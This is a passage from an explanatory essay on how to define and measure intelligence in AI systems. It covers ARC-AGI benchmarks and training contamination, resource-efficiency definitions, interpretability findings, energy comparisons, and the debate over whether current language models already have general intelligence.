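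Training is a larger omission. In the formula, anything relevant to the task that a model learned in training belongs in the denominator, as part of its priors. The tests try to avoid measuring this by using tasks that no one has seen and that need only core knowledge. That protection partly failed for the first two tests. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think took ARC-AGI-2, it received grids of plain numbers and no mention of ARC, yet in its reasoning it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a good deal of ARC data.

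The paper also describes how developers could go further by having a model invent and solve similar tasks, checking its answers with a program, and training it on its successful reasoning. Repeating this over millions of tasks could cover the range of possible tasks so densely that the model would need little or no adaptation to solve a new one. The Foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. Chollet's nearest-match program succeeds in a similar way.

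In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Familiarity with the older format could explain part of the gap, and the loss of the model's reasoning between moves explains some of it too. The Foundation kept 110 of the 135 ARC-AGI-3 games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones. That protects the individual games, but developers can still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind, and no one can tell from the score alone whether they did.

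People don't start from nothing either. Evolution gave them core knowledge, and an adult tester has spent decades watching objects move and collide. Chollet replies that evolution passes on information slowly, so innate knowledge must be fairly limited, and a test can restrict itself to that knowledge. This is a good reason to exclude language and trivia, but it doesn't make the starting points equal, because no one knows exactly what infants are born with or how much of the equivalent knowledge a model has absorbed from text and pictures. The ranking also depends on when we say learning begins. If it begins with the first move of the game, everything earlier counts as priors for both. If it begins at birth for the person and with random weights for the model, the training data count as experience, and a language model reads far more text than anyone could in a lifetime.

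Even a perfectly controlled test covers a limited range of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests in this family may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's score doesn't rule this out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim the model has general intelligence.

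### People and GPT-6 Astra by different measures

ARC Prize had expected that AI would still need more actions than people even after it could finish the games. But on the adapted set-up at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It outperformed the typical person who had finished the same level, by the measure ARC Prize chose to represent intelligence.

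The ranking reverses when measured in money. That run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of 55 games. The testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus for each completed game. Even counting failed attempts, the testers would cost less per completed game unless nearly all of them failed. Most of their fee pays for their time, though, and ARC Prize estimates that electricity equivalent to the brain's energy use would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

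More reasoning did not always cost more. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning effort set to none, and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. With more reasoning, it probably understood the games sooner and so needed fewer moves, each of which uses inference compute. Maximum effort was therefore the better setting whether efficiency is measured in actions or money, although the two measures give different results when comparing people with machines.

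ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost and leaves readers to weigh the two. Neither such a plot nor the partial ordering that Yudkowsky fell back on can by itself rank the two o3 runs, because the higher-scoring run also cost more.

### Intelligence without learning

All these rankings assume that a definition of intelligence should measure learning. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) instead defines it as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce further examples of the same concept. For instance, a system that has seen drawings in the style of Studio Ghibli is intelligent in that respect if judges can't tell its drawings from real ones. The system counts as more intelligent the closer its drawings match, however much data or effort it needed.

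Ng argues that intelligence doesn't require learning. He imagines a language model with fixed weights and no randomness that reliably answers problems in some field. The model can't learn, but he would still call it intelligent in that field. He describes learning as a change in how well a system performs. In his view, Chollet's measure assesses the ability to become competent at new things, which he considers important but separate from intelligence. A system can therefore be highly intelligent but slow to learn, or the reverse.

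Ng's view handles experts better than Chollet's formula, which gives them little credit for tasks in a field they have mastered. Crosby and Shevlin raised the same objection against Wang. Chollet could answer that experts should be tested on unfamiliar tasks. This would distinguish experts who learn quickly from those who learn slowly, but it would still give no credit for knowledge that took years to acquire. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, takes a middle position, accepting efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubting that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

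Ng's definition has the same weakness that Block found in the Turing test. Ng allows a system to qualify by memorising or by trying every possibility, as long as its output is right. By this standard, Block's table is intelligent at conversation and, as Ng accepts, a simple program for solving calculus problems is more intelligent at calculus than most people. His measure may be enough for someone who only needs calculus problems solved, but it doesn't indicate how the program will perform when the problems change.

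## The dispute over doing more with less

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) would count Ng's calculus program as capable but not intelligent. In the paper, a capability is success at a task by any means. Intelligence is the capacity to solve many kinds of problem quickly and with few resources, using a small set of compact concepts that are easy to adapt and reuse. The paper describes this as doing "more with less".

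### Compact concepts and collections of calculators

The concepts they have in mind are coarse-grainings, which replace a detailed description with a much shorter one that still predicts what matters. A detailed description of water in a pipe would include the position and momentum of every molecule, whereas fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. People similarly predict others' behavior from their beliefs and desires, without knowing anything about their neurons.

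Krakauer and colleagues' main example is the inverse-square law. Anything that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so it is a quarter as strong at twice the distance. A physicist who understands this for gravity can apply it to electric charges and sound with little change.

A calculator also contains efficient methods, including series that approximate complicated functions. But it can't draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one for a new purpose, so Krakauer and colleagues deny that it is intelligent, and adding more calculators would not change that. They see a gifted mathematician as almost the opposite, good at analogies and usually rather bad at calculating.

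They suspect that language models do "more with more". They quote Anthropic researchers who found that even simple responses from one of the company's models involve massive complexity, which only an enormous diagram of causes and effects could describe faithfully. They add that the models use energy very inefficiently, and that developers have trained them to do well on benchmarks, which rewards capability alone.

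Krakauer and colleagues also point out how little effort people need to learn from instruction. Monkeys and people can both learn two sets of arbitrary pairings between symbols by trial and error, and their neurons come to represent which set applies. A person who hears an explanation can form the same pattern of neural activity within minutes. Language models follow new instructions too, but Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has shown that an instruction reorganises a model internally in this way. They call intelligence in this sense "an unproven feature" of language models. A test score can't prove it, because a large enough collection of calculators could get the same score.

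### Kilov's archipelago

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that this standard would exclude most human thinking. He begins with a classic experiment on analogy, in which Gick and Holyoak (1980, *Analogical Problem Solving*) asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had first read about a general with a similar problem. The roads to a fortress were full of mines that only a large group would set off, so he sent small groups down many roads at once.

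Without the story, at most 10% of students found the solution. In one experiment, students memorised the story and two irrelevant ones before seeing the tumour problem. Only 3 of 15 solved it (20%), and probably just one of them had noticed the connection. Another group memorised the same stories but was also told that one of them might give a hint, and 11 of 12 solved it (92%). When the general's story was the only one students memorised, 43% solved the problem before the hint and another third after it. Pedone and colleagues (2001) give similar figures for this line of research: about 10% with no story, 30% with one, and a further 50% after a hint.

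Kilov argues that experts are not much more flexible. In one study he cites, surgeons' performance on a keyhole surgery simulator did not correlate with their years of practice or the number of keyhole operations they had done. Only earlier practice on that simulator predicted it. In others, neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart patients, and radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess experts remember positions from real games far better than novices, but they lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. When experimenters changed the rules of bridge, the strongest players had the most trouble adapting.

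Kilov also describes a 1998 tournament in which each player had a computer. Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier, and said that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Kilov concludes that experts usually seem flexible because they have already met many situations and learned a response to each. He suspects that many creative breakthroughs come from producing ideas partly blindly and keeping the few that work. He accepts that the inverse-square law is a real case of doing more with less, but considers such cases rare.

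General intelligence could therefore be what Kilov calls an archipelago of experts, a collection of millions of separate modules. One might diagnose eye diseases and another read legal documents, without sharing any concepts. Kilov argues that if we call a human expert intelligent, we must call this system intelligent too, to be consistent.

### Where the two arguments are weak

The radiation experiment supports Kilov less than he suggests. Most students who memorised the story could apply its solution to a very different problem, but they didn't notice that it was relevant. One extra sentence of instruction raised the success rate from 20% to 92%, which is the kind of low-effort reuse that Krakauer and colleagues admire. The experiment also raises a problem for the archipelago view. Something has to recognise which island can handle a new problem, and the students failed at this step.

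His studies of experts have a similar gap. Chess experts remember real positions by recognising familiar groups of pieces, and each group is itself a coarse-graining, though one useful only in chess. The surgical study compared how well people performed, not how fast they learned. An experienced surgeon might still master a new procedure with less practice than a beginner, which would count as doing more with less.

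Kilov's appeal to consistency also works only if intelligence is a yes-or-no concept. If intelligence comes in degrees, an ordinary expert has some, Newton had more, and an archipelago with no shared concepts has very little, however many islands it contains. Kilov is right, though, that the inverse-square law would be a poor minimum standard, since few people ever come up with anything like it.

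The weak step in Krakauer and colleagues' argument is inferring that a system with a complicated mechanism lacks compact concepts. A neuron-by-neuron description of a mathematician's brain would also be overwhelmingly large, even though the mathematician has compact concepts. In their own example, water has just as many molecules whether or not anyone knows fluid dynamics. The better test is to look inside a model for concepts it uses repeatedly.

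### Shared concepts inside models

Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic research that contains some of the best evidence against their position. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. It looked for features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how they affect one another.

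One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was active for sums such as 36 + 59, in a table of astronomical measurements where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in academic references. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume around 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

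The model also shared concepts across languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features each time. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English request, and the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. Languages shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. A system that only did more with more would probably grow by adding separate parts for each language.

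These examples are selected successes, and the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the requests the researchers tried. The addition feature is also a modest concept, closer to a memorised line of an addition table than to a law of physics. But later research has found reuse elsewhere. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that researchers can generally transfer a model's internal representations of programming languages and functions, and combine them to produce new computations.

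In other results, models often use partly different mechanisms for what people would consider a single skill. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) studies circuits, the sets of internal connections that a model uses for a task. It uses a total of 32 variants of four tasks, including arithmetic, to test whether the circuit for one variant also explains the model's behaviour on another variant of the same task. Among 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

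Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would learn the inverse-square law. They trained it on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Each sample of solar systems produced a different formula. None resembled Newton's law, and some left out distance altogether. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

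Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of this failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided space into thousands of numbered intervals, so the network had to learn which ones were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates and added some noise during training. With these changes, a network given the last 100 positions learned the shape of each planet's ellipse, as Kepler had, while one given only two positions learned the force, as Newton had.

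A tighter limit on memory thus produced the more general concept. An ellipse is also compact, but it is of little use outside orbits. The ellipse-based network still predicted orbits better, because its errors grew more slowly over long stretches. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar situations. Both studies used small networks trained only on orbits, so they show how such concepts can form or fail to form, but not how many of them a large language model has.

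The evidence on language models fits neither side well. Unlike the archipelago Kilov describes, the models share some concepts across tasks and languages, but they also keep separate mechanisms where one would be enough. Their intelligence, as Krakauer and colleagues define it, is a matter of degree, and nobody has measured it in the leading models of 2026.

### What the brain's 20 watts can be compared with

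"Less" in "more with less" can mean fewer concepts or less energy, and the two don't always go together. A pocket calculator does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the power a person needs, yet Krakauer and colleagues use it as their standard example of something unintelligent.

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Google reported in 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. Anyone who takes longer than that to write an equally good answer uses more energy than Gemini. But researchers at Google estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had taken 1,287 megawatt-hours, about as much as 370 brains use in 20 years. Leading models since then have generally needed more energy to train.

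How much training adds to the energy used per answer depends on how often people use the model. Spread over a billion answers, 1,287 megawatt-hours adds 1.3 watt-hours to each, several times the energy used by the Gemini request. Spread over a trillion, it adds almost nothing. The energy used to educate a person can't be spread this way, because one person's education can't be copied to another.

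A fair comparison also has to count the same kinds of energy use on both sides. Google's figure includes cooling and idle machines, while the 20-watt figure for the brain excludes the rest of the body, which the brain can't do without. The answers also need to be equally good. A brain uses about the same power whether or not it is working on the question, so one could attribute all of that energy to the question or hardly any of it.

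### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, proposed a measure for language models that can run on a personal computer or workstation:

intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power in watts

They tested models on about a million requests, including real conversations with ChatGPT and questions that require reasoning. The table gives the best combination of model and chip for each year. The average power can be calculated from the other two figures.

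| Year | Model and chip | Success rate | Accuracy per watt | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

The measure rose 5.3 times in two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

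Watts measure how fast a system uses energy, so the ratio ignores how long an answer takes. A person with the same accuracy and a 20-watt brain would score more than eight times as high as the 2025 system, even if each answer took the person an hour. Dividing by joules, which measure the total energy used, accounts for time, so the machine scores higher if it is more than about eight and a half times as fast as the person. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report both versions. They found an 18-fold improvement per joule, much greater than the improvement per watt, because newer chips also finish sooner. Both versions count only the energy of the main chip. Both also put capability in the numerator, so a calculator would score extremely well on an arithmetic test.

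One of their simulations resembles Kilov's archipelago. A router sent each request to one of four small models or to a large one. When the router chose correctly 80% of the time, the system used 64% less energy than the large model alone and maintained answer quality. The small models were generalists, not narrow experts, but the result shows that a collection can do more with less energy if something selects the right member.

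### A thermodynamic definition

Landauer's principle sets a lower limit on the energy used in computing. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules as heat. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) uses this limit in a measure of the power a system needs for a given level of intelligence. Djordjevic (2026) objects in *Intelligence as Useful Structure* that a performance score doesn't separate useful internal structure from the rest. A crystal is highly ordered and a large random table holds a lot of information, but neither is intelligent.

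Djordjevic defines intelligence as the capacity to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness across many environments, with limited resources. Structure is useful if it carries information about the parts of the future that matter to the system's goal, beyond what its past observations already provide. He measures the efficiency of learning as

acquisition efficiency = gain in useful structure ÷ energy dissipated while learning

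In his worked example, an agent sees two bits in each of eight rounds. One bit determines the right action and the other is noise. He assumes that a simple memory erases two bits per round and a larger table erases three, and he measures the energy in units of Landauer's minimum.

| Agent | What it stores | Useful bits | Energy | Efficiency | Success in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
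| Rule learner | The bit that matters | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 100% |
| Memoriser | All four combinations | 1 | 24 | 0.042 | 54% |
| Noise learner | The noise | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0% |

The rule learner and the memoriser both chose correctly every time in training, so a test of capability could not separate them. They differ in energy use and, above all, in how they perform in a noisier environment. This is a small, quantified example of Krakauer and colleagues' distinction.

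The numbers are much harder to get for a real system. Actual chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, and Djordjevic admits that measuring useful structure is still an open problem. Someone also has to choose the goal that makes information useful. An animal's goal might be survival, while an AI system's is usually whatever its developers or users want.

Once a language model's weights stop changing, they gain no more useful structure, so their acquisition efficiency by this formula is zero. Djordjevic does not conclude that such a model lacks intelligence. He measures the structure it already has and its success across environments separately, and he declines to combine the three quantities into one score. A model could therefore rank above a person for the range of problems it solves but below a person for the energy it used to learn to solve them.

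## The argument that language models already have general intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks conclude that current language models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI). All four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields that include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. They judge a system's intelligence only by its present abilities, so the energy and data it needed for learning don't count.

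They start from an informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They think any precise threshold would be arbitrary, so they reason from clear cases instead. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it, however well it calculates. In the university's account of the work, Johnson lists four requirements that Eddy Chen and colleagues reject:

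- Perfection. Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialty.
- Universality. No individual can do every cognitive task, and no human can control eight arms independently, as an octopus does.
- Human likeness. The human brain is only one possible design for a mind.
- Superintelligence. A system can match people without surpassing them.

A system then needs only breadth and depth, meaning strong performance in each of several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Eddy Chen and colleagues would test for these with the kind of evidence people use to judge each other. Nobody looks inside another person's head to check for understanding. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", and that no single test is decisive.

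Eddy Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson mentions an experiment from March 2025 in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. The expert level includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. AI systems proved major open conjectures later in 2026, so the case at the highest level is stronger now than when they wrote.

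The demand for equal treatment is reasonable, but the evidence covers a narrower range of abilities than the definition does. Conversations, olympiad problems and doctoral-level questions are all text or easily converted into it, unlike many other things people do with their minds, such as finding their way around an unfamiliar house.

### Bodies, goals and the cost of learning

Eddy Chen and colleagues reply to about ten objections, one of which is that a language model has no body. They answer that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not diminish his intelligence. They therefore see the demand for a body as anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, points out that their own definition is anthropocentric, since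 it refers to tasks humans can do. Some of those tasks involve movement, so an intelligent alien could fail the definition. Will Conner adds that people who think a body matters often have a better reason, which is that general intelligence requires adapting to feedback from one's surroundings. This reason counts against a plain chatbot more than against an AI agent, which gets feedback from every program it runs.

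Another objection is that language models don't form goals of their own. Eddy Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* replies that unfamiliar, open-ended situations don't include a set task, so a system that can't decide what is worth doing in them depends on its user, and the general intelligence belongs to the user. Another contributor answers that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after an approach fails, and that companies avoid giving their products independent goals for safety reasons. This answer seems sufficient for intelligence in the ordinary sense. A chemist whose employer chooses every project can still be highly intelligent, but couldn't do the work without being able to break a project into steps.

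The most important objection for resource-use definitions is that language models need far more data than children do. Eddy Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. Though the two are equally skilled, most people would probably call the faster learner more intelligent, so the example supports Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. Johnson reports that Eddy Chen and colleagues regard speed and efficiency as possible products of general intelligence, not as part of it. Anyone who accepts a resource-use definition will reject that premise.

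One contributor to Leiter Reports likens the argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that flight has been achieved. The contributor suggests requiring equal performance from equal energy and space. At Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a related point about speed. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other computer, but usually much more slowly. If intelligent behaviour has to suit its circumstances, the imitation could be much less intelligent than the original.

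### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for things that organisms and machines do well without understanding them. Termites build elaborate mounds without any termite having a plan. A similar objection to the claim that language models are intelligent is that good answers don't prove understanding. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book for manipulating the characters. To people outside the room, he seems to understand Chinese. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* commentary's conclusion to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, whether brain or machine.

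Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raises Block's table of replies at Daily Nous. He accepts that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in people, because we know what kind of being produced it. Similarly, shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if they knew that someone was making convincing imitations. Block's table would be impossibly large, but Maudlin argues that once we grant that an unintelligent system could give the right answers, it is an open question how small such a system can be, and that language models show it can be much smaller than the universe.

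Maudlin's comparison shows that behaviour is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, but not that the machine lacks understanding. Researchers can also examine a machine's internal workings, and they have begun to do this with language models. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares concepts across languages, which looks little like retrieving replies from a table.

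Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that the way language models work is evidence against their having general intelligence. In his view, nobody fully understands how the human mind works, but engineers know how a language model works because they built it to predict text by statistical optimisation. This explains its behaviour without any need to assume intelligence, so establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. However, the training method explains a model's abilities only in the sense that natural selection explains a person's. Bergen says that he and his colleagues in the field do not understand why they succeeded. Vannacci's test also has the odd implication that a complete neuroscience would remove the reason to call people intelligent.

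The evidence that models sometimes succeed for the wrong reasons is harder to dismiss. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, and then did so with photographs they had never seen. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. In a recent comparison, language models and human evaluators often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, the humans tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings. In medical tests, models became unstable after minor changes to the questions, yet they stayed accurate when key information was missing, so they probably didn't need to understand that information to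 answer.

Dennett thought comprehension came in degrees and was built out of many competences, so he would not have taken such findings as proof that comprehension and competence are separate. On this view, the models in the news study lacked a specific competence, recognising when evidence is too weak for a verdict, and so understood less about news sources than their ratings suggested. This is a better answer than Eddy Chen and colleagues' appeal to behaviour alone, because it lets researchers test comprehension one competence at a time. It won't satisfy anyone who, like Searle, thinks no amount of competence adds up to understanding.

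Some failures of comprehension may come from a lack of information. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He explains that judges sometimes rely on political or economic considerations that they leave out of their written opinions, so the models never see them. As one reader replied, this suggests that the models lack information more than intelligence.

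Contributors also disagreed about whether models can go beyond their training data or only fill in gaps between known examples. One pointed out that this contrast is hard to apply because inputs to a language model vary in so many ways at once that almost every new one lies outside the range of the training data. By the usual mathematical definition, the model therefore extrapolates nearly all the time.

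### Intelligence as prediction

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, also concludes that AI is already intelligent, but he bases his argument on what intelligence does. In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he describes it as the ability to model, predict and influence one's future. Living things need this ability to survive, and he sees brains as systems that evolved to predict. A language model learns to predict text. Predicting the text of a chess game well requires some knowledge of chess, and predicting an argument between two people well requires some grasp of what each of them wants. A system that could predict every kind of text well would therefore need most of the abilities that people call intelligence.

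In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already claimed that AGI had arrived. They compared the models of the time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already a general-purpose machine.

His argument explains why training on such a narrow task should produce such broad abilities, which the *Nature* commentary leaves open. But accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the concept one would hope for. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. Defining intelligence in terms of prediction also doesn't settle whether AI systems are intelligent. Joseph Chen made prediction the core of his definition too, but he reached the opposite conclusion because he required predictions to be unprompted and to benefit the predictor.

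### Definitions based on human testing

*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully, through perception and cognition in people and through algorithms in machines. "Maximal" refers to the best a person can do rather than what they usually do. Many people with high test scores make little use of their ability in daily life, and intelligence correlates with typical intellectual engagement at only about 0.45. A machine's best performance can depend on how much inference compute it is allowed. The definition sets no limit, so o3's high-compute run on ARC-AGI-1 would be a better measure of its intelligence than its low-compute run.

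The word "novel" separates intelligence from achievement and expertise. Most adults can repeat back about seven digits. After some 250 hours of practice, two students could repeat 68 and 82, and one later reached 106. But practice with digits doesn't even help people remember letters. Participants who took a well-known test of completing patterns of shapes three times got about two more of the 36 questions right each time, but their reasoning did not improve. AI developers often train systems on similar puzzles, and sometimes on the test questions themselves. Gignac and Szodorai therefore concluded in 2024 that AI had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was much less evidence of intelligence.

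The evidence has changed since then. GPT-6 Astra completed private ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the human baseline. It had never seen those games, although its developers may have trained it on similar ones. A proof of an open conjecture can't come from a leaked answer, either. The definition also requires tests with widely accepted right answers, which makes comparisons fair but excludes many tasks that call for wisdom or creativity.

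*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing which test scores rise and fall together. A system can earn up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities, and a total of 100 would be AGI.

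| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

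The project's website lists Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for only these two models, so it doesn't show how far the leading models of December 2026 are from 100. Even an up-to-date total could mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points but none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the averaging, because strengths can hide gaps. Under the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's total would be zero.

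GPT-5's score of zero for memory also depends on what counts as the system. GPT-5 can work with a long record of earlier text, and an AI agent can keep notes, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider long inputs an inefficient workaround for missing memory. Eddy Chen and colleagues could answer with David Duffy's comparison, at Daily Nous, to people who can't form new memories because of a brain disorder. We don't deny that these people have general intelligence.

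Speed is the only item in the table that directly measures the use of a resource. GPT-5 scored no higher on it than GPT-4, partly because it often thinks for a long time before answering. Learning efficiency and energy are not scored separately. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a different weighting could change the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* nevertheless credits the scheme with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so nobody can drop the ones on which a favoured system does badly. The paper adds that covering ten abilities does not show that any of them works under new conditions.

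### What an IQ score means in a machine

Language models have also taken ordinary intelligence tests. Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, found a steep rise in scores on a test from Mensa Norway and on offline tests. Recent models matched and sometimes exceeded highly capable people. However, Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, reports on a study in which older models did very well on verbal reasoning but struggled with visual and numerical puzzles.

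An IQ score compares a person with other people: 100 is average, and 130 is higher than about 98% of the population. The score is informative because human abilities are correlated, at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, so people who do well on verbal tasks usually do fairly well on spatial and memory tasks too. A psychologist can therefore learn a lot from 90 minutes of puzzles, and the result helps predict success at school and work.

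The same correlations may not hold for a machine. A person who could repeat a hundred digits after one hearing would probably have an exceptional memory for other things as well, while a voice recorder can repeat thousands and do nothing else. If a language model scores 130, we know how well it did on those puzzles, but not whether it has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests made for AI. Human tests could still be useful if researchers showed that the scores predict what a model does elsewhere. Gignac and Szodorai recommend testing this against outcomes such as a system's contribution to science or productivity.

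### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think the search for a human-level score is a mistake. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general as the range of goals and environments grows. Reducing this to a single number would require listing every kind of task and deciding how much each should count. One set of choices might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, equally plausible set might give a very different result. Leike and Hutter showed that this problem can be serious for the formula Legg and Hutter proposed, because changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking.

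Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against using people as the standard for general intelligence. Humans learn language easily but are poor at abstract logic, and a test that ignored echolocation would be unfair to dolphins. The pair call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence combines abilities far above ours with errors that few people would make, because its internal workings differ from ours.

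They conclude that an odd error on its own doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program gives it the wrong label. Later experiments showed that such programs respond consistently to features that are really in the image but that people can't see, though some critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. People make strange mistakes too, as optical illusions show, and nobody thinks this disproves their intelligence. They also conclude that a high score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't prove that a system has broad abilities.

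A contributor to Leiter Reports cited a test in which the economist Gary Smith asked language models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the animal well but put the labels in more or less random places, with "ear" pointing to a foot. The contributor concluded that the models know text and not the world. Another reader, who works on computer vision, thought it was probably an engineering problem, because developers had trained the visual components separately and attached them afterwards. The error shows a gap in what those models could do with pictures, but it gives little reason to doubt their ability in mathematics or law.

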